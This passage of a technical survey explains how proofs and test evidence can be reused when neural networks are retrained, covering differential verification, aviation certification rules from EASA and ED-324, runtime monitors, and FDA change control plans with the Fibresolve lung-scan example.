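A proof can also be divided at one of the network's layers. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) does this with templates, which are regions of possible values at a middle layer, such as "the first unit is between 0.5 and 3.5 and the second between −2 and 1". The tool proves that any values inside the template lead to the right output. For each input region, it can then skip the later layers if it shows that the early layers produce only values inside the template.

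A template saves work when many input regions share it. For example, to prove that no 2-by-2 patch of altered pixels can make a network misread a 28-by-28 image of a digit, a tool has to check 729 patch positions. Without a template, it has to follow the region for each position through the entire network.

When the weights change, the tool adjusts the template slightly and proves once that the adjusted template still leads to the right output. If the new network sends an input region outside the template, the tool follows that region through the remaining layers as usual. The median speed-up was 1.55 for networks with rounded weights and 1.48 for networks with 10 to 90 percent of their weights removed, and the maximum was 4.1. Unlike IVAN, this tool does not keep splitting a problem until it reaches a definite answer, so it can fail to prove a property that is true.

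A template resembles the guarantees of Fenn and colleagues. The early layers are guaranteed to produce values within the template, and the later layers are guaranteed to produce the right output if they receive such values. If a developer changes only the early layers, the old proof about the later layers remains valid. If the developer changes only the last layer, as often happens when someone adapts a network to a new task, the old calculation of what reaches that layer remains valid. In both cases developers can keep the evidence because, as in conventional software, it concerns an identified part that has not changed. This no longer works if fine-tuning changes every layer.

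In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found that templates cannot be expected to save time for some combinations of network, training method and dataset, because the set of units that stay active, or stay inactive, varies too much. Their tool, FastCert, detects such cases and does not use templates for them. It was on average 1.3 times as fast as an earlier template method.

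### When the inputs change as well

Chih-Hong Cheng and Rongjie Yan (2020) used the term continuous safety verification for carrying proofs over when a developer fine-tunes a network or finds that it must handle a wider range of inputs. Their method reuses the ranges that an earlier proof calculated inside the network. In 2021 Tianhao Wei and Changliu Liu studied the same two kinds of change, aiming to repeat verification while a system is in use. Ugare and colleagues note that Cheng and Yan's method applied only to fully connected networks, and Wei and Liu's only to fairly small networks with changes in the last layer.

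If the weights stay the same and only the input range grows, the old proof still holds for the old range. Suppose the alarm's property now has to hold whenever x2 is at least 0.45 instead of 0.5. Engineers need to check only the inputs where x2 is between 0.45 and 0.5. The highest output there is exactly 0.3, when x1 is 0.55 and x2 is 0.45, so the property still holds, but it would fail if the range extended down to 0.44.

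Reusing Ariane 4's software on Ariane 5 was a change of this kind. A proof's input range is explicit, so engineers can check it against the new conditions.

Verification tools can also save work when they run several related queries on one unchanged network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that stores combinations of unit states already ruled out and skips them in later queries, which makes verification up to 1.9 times faster. But these results depend on the weights, so a developer cannot simply reuse them for a fine-tuned network.

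### Bounding the difference between two versions

Differential verification compares the old and new networks directly. Like equivalence checking for conventional programs, it can show that the two behave alike without a specification of correct behaviour. Researchers use two main definitions of "alike".

Equivalence within a tolerance means that the outputs of two networks *f* and *f′* never differ by more than a chosen amount ε in a region X of inputs. *SimCert* (2026), which concerns compressed networks, writes this for a single output as

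|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X.

Two networks are top-1 equivalent if they rank the same option first for every input in X, even if their scores differ. In ACAS Xu, the option ranked first is the advice with the lowest score.

Calculating each network's output range separately and subtracting gives a very loose bound on the difference between them. Over all possible readings, the old alarm's output lies between −1.8 and 1.2, and the new one's between −1.7 and 1.2. These ranges alone would allow a difference of 3.0, although the true difference is never more than 0.1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example with two identical copies of a network, where separate ranges fail to show that the outputs are equal, while tracking the difference gives exactly zero.

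ReluDiff, introduced by Brandon Paulsen and colleagues in 2020, tracks the difference through both networks one layer at a time. Suppose a unit multiplies an incoming value *a* by a weight *w* in the old network, and *a′* by *w′* in the new one. The difference between the products is

w′a′ − wa = w′(a′ − a) + (w′ − w)a.

The first term is the difference caused by earlier layers, and the second is the difference caused by the changed weight. The tool adds up both terms over all the unit's inputs. If the unit is active in both networks, the difference passes through unchanged, and if it is inactive in both, the difference becomes zero. If the tool cannot determine which case applies, it allows for the worst case. For the alarm, this gives the same limit of 0.1 as before.

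NeuroDiff, also published in 2020 by the same group, used finer approximations to extend the method to larger networks. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber and colleagues, 2024) replaced ReluDiff's simple ranges with zonotopes, shapes that represent how several quantities vary together. It also used the classifier's reported confidence.

Requiring both networks to make the same top choice on every input is usually too strict for a large region. Almost any weight change slightly moves the boundary between two decisions, so the networks will disagree on some inputs near it, as the two versions of the alarm do. A developer can still try to prove that the networks agree wherever the old one was confident.

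### How much margin is left

Engineers can keep an old result without analysing the property again if they can prove a limit on how much the network's output has changed. If the old network met a requirement with a margin of at least m, and the relevant output has changed by at most d, the new network meets it with a margin of at least m − d.

For the alarm, the old proof showed that y was at most 0.2 where the limit was 0.3, so the margin m is 0.1. The weight change raises y by at most 0.1, so the remaining margin is at least zero and the property still holds. This estimate is pessimistic, because the maximum of y is still 0.2 after the change. The largest change occurs when both readings are 1, where y is far below the limit. Engineers can make the estimate less pessimistic by dividing the region and comparing the margin with the change in each part.

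When a requirement compares two scores, the scores can move towards each other. Suppose an old proof for an ACAS Xu network shows that the "clear of conflict" score is always at least 0.30 above the lowest score. If differential verification shows that no score changes by more than 0.04, the gap can shrink by at most 0.08, so the new network keeps a margin of at least 0.22.

Repeated updates use up the margin:

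| Version | Largest proved reduction of the gap | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0.30 |
| Update 1 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Update 2 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Update 3 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Update 4 | 0.08 | None (−0.02) |

The fourth update may still be safe, but the old proof no longer shows it. The FAA's figures for spare memory and processing time guard against a similar accumulation of small changes. A developer can compare the fourth update directly with the baseline. If some of the changes cancelled out, the total difference might be only 0.12, leaving a margin of 0.18.

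The same reasoning applies to test results. Suppose an ACAS Xu network has been through an expensive flight trial, and engineers recorded every set of inputs and scores. If the gap between the best and second-best scores was always larger than the most the weight change could shrink it, the new network would have given the same advice throughout, and the flights would have gone the same way. Engineers could check this more simply by running the new network on the recorded inputs. A proof also covers the inputs in between, which the aircraft might encounter on a later flight.

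The calculation requires a small d as well as recorded margins. d would rarely be small for two networks trained from different random starting weights. For example, the two image classifiers that Yan and colleagues compared disagreed on too many images for any useful limit to exist.

### What tools can verify in 2026

The first tools took between seconds and days to check an ACAS Xu property, and some checks never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 combinations of network and property, or six hours in total. For networks this small, developers may find it simpler to repeat the whole proof after each change, because a fivefold speed-up matters much less when the full proof takes hours instead of weeks.

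Neural network verification is growing quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams, and a year later the competition had 11 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. This result doesn't show how well the tool would do on an arbitrary network, because the participants voted on which sets of problems to include in that track.

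The networks ranged from a few hundred weights to 138 million, but the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network classifies photographs, and some of its verification problems let only a single pixel vary. Covering a broad range of inputs is much harder, because more units can then be either active or inactive.

Results for robust image classifiers give a better idea of the limits. Ladner and colleagues describe a network, trained to make proofs easier, that sorts small photographs into ten categories. It was right on 83.5 percent of the test images. For 66.0 percent, α,β-CROWN proved that it would remain right if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 2 parts in 255, a barely visible amount. For 6.6 percent, the tool had no answer after 1,000 seconds. Another set of problems used image classifiers based on transformers, the design behind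 modern language models, which have billions of weights. Because transformers are hard to verify, the team that proposed these problems kept the classifiers to two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights.

The 2026 competition also introduced a new format for writing properties, including ones that involve several networks. Unlike the old format, it lets developers state directly that an old and a new version of a network are equivalent, which should make it easier to compare tools for differential verification.

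### Whether to trust the tool

A developer who replaces tests with a proof relies on the program that produced the proof being correct. In the competition's main track, judges recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They recorded one from the winner and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, although its developers at Stony Brook University had an AI system write it over two months. These counts do not separate false reports of violations, which waste time, from false proofs, which could put an unsafe network into service.

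Rounding errors are also a concern because many tools reason about exact numbers, while a computer rounds after each step of a calculation. According to Ladner and colleagues, an input very close to the limit can therefore count as a violation on one system and not on another. A new processor or software library could change the result in the same way even if the weights stay the same, so engineers should not rely on a proof with almost no margin.

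Some tools can output a proof that a simpler program can check independently. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. This would help with recertification, because an assessor could recheck the stored proof without trusting the tool that found it.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

A proof covers only the stated property. The ACAS Xu property above forbids the advice "clear of conflict" in a head-on encounter, but a network that advised the wrong turn would still satisfy it, so an update could make the turns worse without affecting the proof. The designers of ACAS Xu at least have the original table to use as a much fuller specification.

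Most large networks have no such table. Nobody can write "there is a person on the track" as a condition on the brightness of pixels, so researchers instead prove that the network's answer stays the same when a particular photograph changes slightly. Such a proof doesn't cover a new photograph of the same person from another angle. The broad misalignment that can follow narrow fine-tuning is even harder to specify, since developers would have to define a harmful answer mathematically and cover every question a user might ask.

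Extensive retraining is less of an obstacle if a property can be written down and a new proof is feasible, because a developer can then verify the new network from scratch. The result is just as strong as a proof for a network that hardly changed. Retraining does make the old tree much less useful, particularly if its splits refer to individual units, since unit 17 in a network trained from scratch may have nothing to do with unit 17 in the old one. Splits of the input region do not have this problem, because "distance below 1,650 feet" means the same for any network.

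One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a text filter that detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 weights classifies the list. The tools verify only the small network. If the developer updates the language model, the same sentences produce different numbers, and the input regions in the old proof may no longer correspond to the questions they were meant to cover, even though the small network has not changed.

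## How machine-learning safety standards treat a retrained model

A developer who retrains a network in an aircraft or a car also has to satisfy a regulator or an assessor. DO-178C and ISO 26262 assume that engineers derive code step by step from requirements. They don't derive a network's weights that way, so regulators and standards bodies are writing separate rules for machine learning. In aviation, most of these rules were still drafts in 2026.

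### Which rules exist

EASA's concept paper on machine learning is probably the most detailed public text. EASA calls the current version, Issue 2, a first set of objectives and not yet definitive guidance, though it can apply the objectives to individual certification projects. The paper covers systems that assist people or act under their full oversight. For now, EASA will accept machine learning only in parts developed to Level C or lower, and the limit is Level D if the network learns from unlabelled examples.

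In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) dates Issue 2 to March 2024 and lists two later proposals. The first, NPA 2025-07 from November 2025, contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA wrote in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. The second, from June 2026, is a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper. It extends the paper to further kinds of AI and to systems that may operate with no human present, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

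In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center compared some of the objectives in Issue 2 with those in the proposed Issue 3. They found that the objective to verify a trained model against its requirements is worded almost identically in both.

Industry is preparing its own standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE, an American engineering society, calls ARP6983. It went to open consultation in 2025, according to the references in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026). *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target date. The new standard builds on DO-178C, and *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that regulators will accept the new standard as a way to show compliance. *Implementation of airborne ML models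 with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) reports that the draft, like EASA's paper, covers only functions whose failure would have major or minor consequences, not hazardous or catastrophic ones.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and planned work but does not list activities to repeat after retraining. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements ISO 26262 and defines a separate lifecycle for data sets. A car maker that retrains a network must also decide, under UN Regulation 156, whether the old test results still cover the updated car.

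### No learning in service

EASA does not currently accept systems that can learn while in use, and requires developers to confirm that theirs cannot. ED-324 likewise addresses only models trained before installation. The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, whose behaviour stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change.

Excluding networks that learn in flight makes incremental recertification possible in principle. If training happens only on the ground, every retrained network is a new version that engineers can compare with the approved one. A network that adjusted its weights during each flight would have no baseline for that comparison, and two aircraft with the same approved software would soon behave differently.

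Developers will still want to retrain their networks. EASA notes that a network's operating conditions can drift away from those in its training data, and advises developers to check recorded data for this drift.

### What EASA traces to what

Suppose a network finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's camera, and one requirement covers landings in light snow. Under Issue 2, the developer builds a chain of records:

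1. The conditions in which the aircraft system will operate determine the ranges the network must handle, such as brightness, distance and amount of snow. EASA calls these ranges the operational design domain.
2. The ranges and the requirements determine what the data must contain and how accurate the labels must be.
3. Each data set links back to its original photographs through every cleaning and conversion step, and the developer must be able to reproduce each step.
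4. The developer records the network's architecture, the training settings and the training results.
5. Tests check the trained network against its requirements.
6. A description of the trained network becomes the specification for the code on the aircraft.

The baseline therefore includes more than it does for conventional software. EASA expects developers to version-control the collected data, the training and test data sets, and the tools that processed them. Relabeling a hundred photographs changes the baseline, even before any retraining.

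Some choices, such as the loss function used in training, may not trace to any higher-level requirement. Developers must report the requirements that result from these choices to the system's safety assessors.

### Why retraining puts the whole model in doubt

These records are thorough, but they treat the trained model as a single item. They link a requirement to data and tests, and the data to the model, but they don't link the snow requirement to particular weights.

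Suppose the runway network has 12 requirements with 20 tests each, and the developer adds 2,000 photographs of snowy runways and retrains it. If one conventional component handled snow and no other component depended on it, engineers might repeat only the 20 snow tests. Here, the new photographs are linked to the snow requirement, which is the reason for the change, but they are also linked to the trained model. The model is linked to all 12 requirements, so the affected area contains all 240 tests.

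EASA similarly writes that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". Like CENELEC, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* points out that a trained network has no detailed design that engineers could trace from requirements to code. A frozen network on a given computer normally gives the same output for the same input, however, so the paper goes too far in suggesting that networks are not deterministic.

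Better trace links might not shrink the affected area. The negative flips that Yan and colleagues found show that retraining can turn right answers wrong even when they have no obvious connection to the new data. Interpretability research may eventually supply finer links, but a developer cannot yet use them to show that a requirement is unaffected.

Developers can, however, divide the function between several networks. For a simplified collision-avoidance system that advises turns, Christensen and colleagues used 40 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are closest. Conventional code selects which network to use. If a developer retrains one network, the other 39 still give the same answers to the same inputs, so their individual test results remain valid. But the retrained network's advice affects where the aircraft flies next, and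 therefore the other networks' inputs, so the developer would have to repeat simulations of whole encounters.

By this argument, trace links alone do not justify keeping the other 220 results. If those tests run automatically, repeating them may take only a few minutes of computing, but flight trials would be far more expensive to repeat.

### What a developer has to repeat

A table in Issue 2 lists four kinds of change to the use of an approved model and the objectives that apply again after each. Elsewhere in the paper, EASA covers transfer learning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a new or adapted task.

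| Change | Data work | Training and model tests | Implementation on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same function in new conditions, such as another airport | Repeat for the new conditions | Repeat most | Repeat most |
| New function, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| New version of the training software | Keep | Repeat | Repeat |
| New computer on the aircraft | Keep | Keep | Repeat |
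| Transfer learning | Repeat, with one possible exemption | Repeat | Repeat |

In every row of the table, the developer also does final checks that the data and verification work are complete. Where the table shows "keep", EASA lets the developer take credit for records from the earlier project.

When the training software changes, all 15 objectives for training and testing the model apply again, even if the function and the data stay the same. CENELEC, by contrast, lets a railway supplier rely on evidence for an earlier compiler version under certain conditions. The stricter rule for training software seems justified if the developer retrains the model with the new software, because even different random starting weights can change which inputs a network gets wrong.

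EASA notes that developers using transfer learning commonly freeze the early layers and train only the last ones. It still applies all the training objectives and gives no credit for the frozen layers. This may be stricter than necessary for a small network with a proof, because researchers can reuse the proof's calculations about unchanged layers.

The table has no column for retraining a model on more data while keeping the function, conditions and tools the same. EASA introduces this part of the paper by saying that "modifications to previously developed models is not warranted", which could mean that it advises against them or that the guidance does not cover them. The rules for transfer learning are the nearest match, and a cautious developer would follow them and repeat everything. It would help if EASA clarified this in the final Issue 3.

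### Test data that wear out

Repeating the tests is also less simple than with conventional code. EASA warns that if developers correct the data or the training settings in response to poor test results, the old test data may no longer be valid, and the developers may need a new, independent set.

Testing many retrained versions and choosing one that passes raises the chance of installing an inadequate model. Suppose a developer produces 20 versions, all slightly worse than the requirement, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing the test by luck. If the results were independent, the probability that at least one version passed would be 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 percent. The developer could then install a version that passed the test but does not meet the requirement. Results on a shared test set are not fully independent, so the actual figure would differ, but it would still be higher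 than 5 percent.

Engineers can rerun a regression test for a door lock indefinitely because it checks a stated rule. Test photographs, however, are a sample of the situations the network will encounter, and a sample gives an unbiased estimate only if it has not influenced the choice of network. A developer who plans yearly retraining therefore needs to collect several test sets or keep gathering new ones. Conventional impact analysis does not require this ongoing data collection.

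### Can weights count as parameter data?

Under DO-178C, a developer can change a parameter data item, a file of values stored separately from the code, without verifying the code again. If a neural network's weights qualified as a parameter data item, a retrained network would be a new data file for an approved program.

When developers prepare a trained network for an aircraft, they fix the weights as constants and remove the parts needed only for training. The remaining program multiplies, adds and compares numbers in a fixed order. In a simple network, the number of operations is the same for any weights, so measurements of running time and memory can remain useful after retraining. Valot and colleagues describe how ED-324 separates training from implementation. In the first half of the process, developers train a model and check that it performs well enough. In the second half, engineers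 use an unambiguous description of the model to implement it under DO-178C and show that the code preserves its behaviour.

Parameter data items need requirements that define a valid file, and evidence that the code is safe with every valid file. Engineers can specify the number of weights and the range of each. But a file of zeros would meet that specification, and an ACAS Xu network that used it would give every manoeuvre the same score in every encounter. Engineers can't exclude such files by specifying the correct weights, because the purpose of training is to find them.

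The evidence for the code may depend on the weights. Valot and colleagues propose a way to apply the trained model's test results to the version on the aircraft, which can differ slightly because of rounding. Suppose the requirement permits a maximum error of R, and the trained model's largest error on the test inputs is E. If the two versions' outputs never differ by more than R − E on those inputs, the aircraft version also meets the requirement on them.

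Suppose a network estimates a helicopter's weight, and R is 100 kg. The trained model is wrong by at most 92 kg, which leaves 8 kg for differences in the implementation. The aircraft version differs by at most 5 kg, so it passes. After retraining, the largest error is 97 kg. The new model still meets the requirement, but only 3 kg remain, so an implementation that differed by 5 kg might not meet it. Engineers also have to measure the rounding differences again, because these depend on the network's weights. They can avoid this by making the aircraft version reproduce the training software's results bit for bit, which Valot and colleagues treat as the strictest of several levels. That takes more work, and a new computer or compiler may break the exact match.

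Under EASA's table, a developer who moves a model to a new aircraft computer keeps the training evidence, but every listed change that involves new training still requires the developer to meet the implementation objectives. For the code, however, EASA refers to its existing rules for aircraft software, which recognise parameter data. A developer could therefore argue for keeping part of the code evidence.

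The argument for treating weights as parameter data is sound only for the claim that the program correctly calculates whatever network the file describes, within stated limits on the weights. That claim can still hold after retraining, but whether the network finds the runway depends on the weights in the file and has to be shown again. The developer would not have to review unchanged code, but would have to repeat the behavioural tests, which are probably the larger part of the work.

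### Putting a boundary around the network

Developers can also accept that the whole network is in the affected area and stop the effects at its boundary. They place the network in its own partition and add a monitor, a conventional program that checks the network's output or the vehicle's state and switches to a simple fallback if either is about to cross a limit. If the safety argument depends only on the monitor and the fallback, it still holds when the weights change, as with the railway safety bag. EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" and may need to deal with the remaining risk by other means.

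Suppose a survey drone uses a neural network to hold a steady height over flat farmland, and the drone must never go below 10 metres. The flight controller limits the rate of descent to 5 metres per second, whatever the network commands. A monitor reads a radar altimeter ten times a second. If the drone drops below a certain height, the monitor disconnects the network and makes the drone climb.

Engineers choose that height by assuming the worst case. Just after a check, the drone may be descending at full speed slightly above the limit. It descends another 1.5 metres during the 0.1 seconds until the next check and the 0.2 seconds before the motors respond. If it then slows at 2.5 metres per second every second, it needs 5²/(2 × 2.5), or 5 metres, to stop descending. Ignoring errors in the altimeter, the monitor must therefore act at 16.5 metres.

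This calculation does not use the network's weights. Suppose the old evidence consists of 200 tests of the network, 100 of the flight controller, 60 of the monitor and 40 of the partition. After retraining, the developer repeats the 200 network tests and can keep the results of the other 200. The new network must still fit its memory and time limits, and the monitor must not rely on the camera or on anything else that the network can disturb.

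The boundary is less complete if the safety argument depends on how often the monitor has to act. If the monitor fails once in 10,000 interventions and the old network triggered it once in 100 hours, the drone would break the height limit about once in a million hours. A retrained network that flies lower and triggers the monitor every hour raises this to once in 10,000 hours, even though the monitor is unchanged. The monitor's test results are still valid, but engineers have to measure how often the new network triggers the monitor before they use those results.

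The drone can also cause harm without triggering the monitor, such as by flying into a power line at a height of 20 metres. Engineers could add an obstacle sensor and a second monitor, but each monitor covers only a danger someone has foreseen. The fallback can be dangerous too, for example if the drone climbs into the path of another aircraft.

Using a monitor does not exempt the developer from work on the network either. EASA does not currently allow a lower assurance level for items in the part of the system that contains the network.

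### When the right answers are known

For a few functions, developers can check every answer. Christensen and colleagues combined networks with what they call a safety net in two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. As in ACAS Xu, the networks compress a large table of correct advice. A table for the full system would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes. A separate correction table stores the cases that the networks get wrong.

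The developer builds the correction table after training by running each network on every entry in the full table and recording each wrong answer. In flight, the program looks in the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

| System | Networks | Inputs checked | Network correct | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 40 | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB |
| Climbs and descents | 9 | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 222.8 MiB |

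Even a badly trained network would be safe on these inputs, since the correction table would grow to cover its errors. But unlike the drone's monitor, the table depends on the network's weights. A retrained network may be wrong on different inputs, so the developer has to discard the old table and build a new one. Replacing all the old evidence would be quick. At the speeds that Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation, running every input once would take less than a minute for the turn system and about half an hour for the other, compared with 77 and 269 hours of training.

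The guarantee covers only the listed inputs. In flight, the program rounds the actual situation to the nearest listed one, whereas the original systems interpolate between neighbouring entries. Mathieu Damour and colleagues used an earlier version of the method to prove agreement over continuous regions, but for only one value of the time until the aircraft are closest. The newer turn system covers eight values. A production system would also have many more inputs. Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion for each part of the full ACAS Xu, compared with 53,792 for each network in their turn system.

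The method also requires a complete table of correct answers, which does not exist for finding a runway in a photograph. A simple monitor is also hard to build for that task. It could compare the network's answer with a position from satellite navigation, but it would be only as reliable as the satellite signal, and an aircraft may need the camera precisely when that signal is missing or wrong. A second network could check the first, but it would need its own safety evidence, and the developer would face the same questions whenever the second network was retrained.

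## Medical devices whose future changes are approved in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer describes the changes and how it will test them in a predetermined change control plan. If the manufacturer later retrains the device's neural network as planned and the new version passes the agreed tests, it can release the update without another application. The FDA will also consider plans for models that update themselves during use, but EASA does not currently accept such models in aircraft.

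### The law and the three parts of a plan

Without a plan, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, FDA proposed the plans in 2019. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

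Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, FDA may clear a plan for such a device if the device is safe and effective without the changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The statute also requires a company that uses the device as a predicate for a new product to compare the product with the version FDA reviewed, not with one changed under the plan. Otherwise, FDA could judge new products against versions it had never examined.

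In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the agency recommends what a plan for an AI device should contain. It published this guidance on 4 December 2024 and, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, reissued it on 18 August 2025. A plan has the same three parts in both versions:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device should reach.
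- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change, with the criteria for accepting it.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the tests control the risks.

FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include improving accuracy by retraining on more data, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of its existing patients. The device must keep its intended use.

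The impact assessment differs from a conventional impact analysis because the manufacturer writes it before the new model exists. The manufacturer therefore cannot trace what the new weights will affect, and can only identify what might go wrong and which test would reveal it.

### From new data to a released update

The modification protocol has four elements, starting with data. The manufacturer explains how it will collect and label new cases and keep the test data away from the people who develop the model. The test cases should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases. FDA also asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data as patients and medical practice change.

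The manufacturer identifies which parts of the model may change during retraining and what triggers it, such as a certain amount of new data or a decline in accuracy. If only part of the software changes, FDA asks how the manufacturer will ensure that the other functions are unaffected. Conventional impact analysis therefore still applies to the code around the model.

The manufacturer fixes the performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. It tests the new version against both the previous version and the original, which makes it harder for a series of small losses to go unnoticed. If the new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

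The last element is the update procedure, in which the manufacturer describes how it will install the new version, inform users and monitor the results. FDA asks whether there will be criteria for returning devices to an earlier version, but does not require every plan to include them.

FDA suggests a table that links each planned change to the methods for all four elements. These trace links connect a type of change to a set of tests, with no intermediate link to the model's weights.

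One of FDA's hypothetical examples describes a change that a plan does not cover. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the manufacturer finds that the model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

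A manufacturer that departs from its plan may also need a new submission, and selling the device without one can be illegal. Ballard Spahr (2025), another law firm, notes that most changes to the plan itself need a new submission too.

### A plan for software that reads lung scans

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses CT scans of people who may have a disease that inflames or scars the lungs. It looks for one such disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), and reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". Specialists consider the result along with other evidence.

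The FDA cleared a change control plan for Imvaria's Fibresolve on 7 November 2025 (FDA, 2025). Under the plan, Imvaria may change the model's architecture, train it on new data, and add inputs such as age, sex and lung function, as long as the scan remains an input. Each new version must perform no worse than the one before, within statistical limits. The plan does not cover software for detecting a different disease.

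The public summary of the plan gives no numerical limits, but the company's researchers published them with the results of the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026). Sensitivity, the share of IPF patients the software detects, must be significantly above 30 percent, and specificity, the share of other patients it leaves unflagged, must be significantly above 80 percent. The new version must also be non-inferior to the old one, which means that the confidence interval for the change in each measure must exclude a loss of 10 percentage points or more.

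| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (83 patients with IPF) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity (217 patients without IPF) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed. It disagreed with version 1 on 10 of the 300 patients, and the totals imply that it corrected eight errors and introduced two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11 percent of the time, so the improvement may be due to chance.

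Version 2 misclassified two of the 222 patients whom version 1 had classified correctly. This negative flip rate of 0.9 percent is far lower than in the retrained image classifiers that Yan and colleagues studied. One likely reason is that version 2 keeps the old network and combines its output with that of a new one. For the 29 patients without a lung function measurement, the software uses the old network alone, so its output is unchanged and their old results remain valid in the strict sense.

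The fixed thresholds leave less room for decline than the 10-point margin suggests. To show at the 5 percent significance level that its sensitivity exceeds 30 percent, a version has to detect at least 33 of the 83 IPF cases among these 300 patients. Version 1 detected 34, so successive updates could not each lose a few points and keep passing on this test set.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that FDA authorised the plan with the original device. But FDA's summary of that authorisation does not mention a plan, and the agency's November 2025 letter describes the clearance of one.

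### Why nobody has to trace the change

Under a change control plan, the manufacturer accepts that retraining may affect every output, so it retests the whole model. But it reuses the earlier judgement that a device with this performance is worth using.

FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the record of the original review, concluded that the software's probable benefits outweighed its risks. This conclusion depended on how often the software was right, which patients it was for, and the specialists who would check its results. The network's weights mattered only through the answers they produced. The conclusion should therefore still hold for a new version, however much the weights have changed, if it makes no more errors on the same kinds of patients and doctors use it in the same way.

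When the FDA approves a plan, it approves the test that the retrained network will have to pass. The network itself has not yet been tested, unlike a gain within the FAA's pre-tested band.

For the model itself, the manufacturer therefore needs three premises in place of the four about dependencies: that the test patients resemble future patients, that the measures capture the errors that matter, and that nobody has fitted the model to the test.

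The first of these is doubtful for Fibresolve. The test scans date from 2005 to 2018, and FDA warned in the original review that the results might not apply to modern equipment. FDA also required a further study with newer images after the device went on sale. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues nevertheless tested version 2 on the same 300 patients.

Only 137 of those patients had scans with slices thin enough for the device's approved use. On these scans, version 2 had a specificity of 84.5 percent (confidence interval 76.0 to 90.4 percent), so the true figure may not exceed 80 percent. The published figures imply that both of the newly wrong answers were in this group. FDA had raised the same concern about version 1, and had disagreed with how the original study set its endpoints. The plan requires new versions to meet the original study's standards, so it preserves the weaknesses of those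 standards.

### Testing every version on the same patients

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues had good reasons to reuse the test patients. Testing both versions on identical patients removes differences between patient groups and is much more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision. The diagnoses are also unusually reliable, because doctors examined surgical tissue from 95 percent of the patients. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the result is not an independent validation.

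But medical test data, like aircraft test data, become less reliable when a company uses them to choose between versions. With 83 IPF patients and a true sensitivity of 41 percent, chance typically shifts the measured sensitivity by about 5 points. The highest-scoring of ten equally good versions would then appear up to about 8 points more sensitive than it is, close to the 10-point margin.

FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about the data, but it does not set a limit or prescribe a method. One solution is for an outside organisation to hold the data and report only "pass" or "fail". If the organisation allowed ten attempts and made the test strict enough that an inadequate version had a 0.5 percent chance of passing each time, the chance that any inadequate version would pass would be at most 5 percent.

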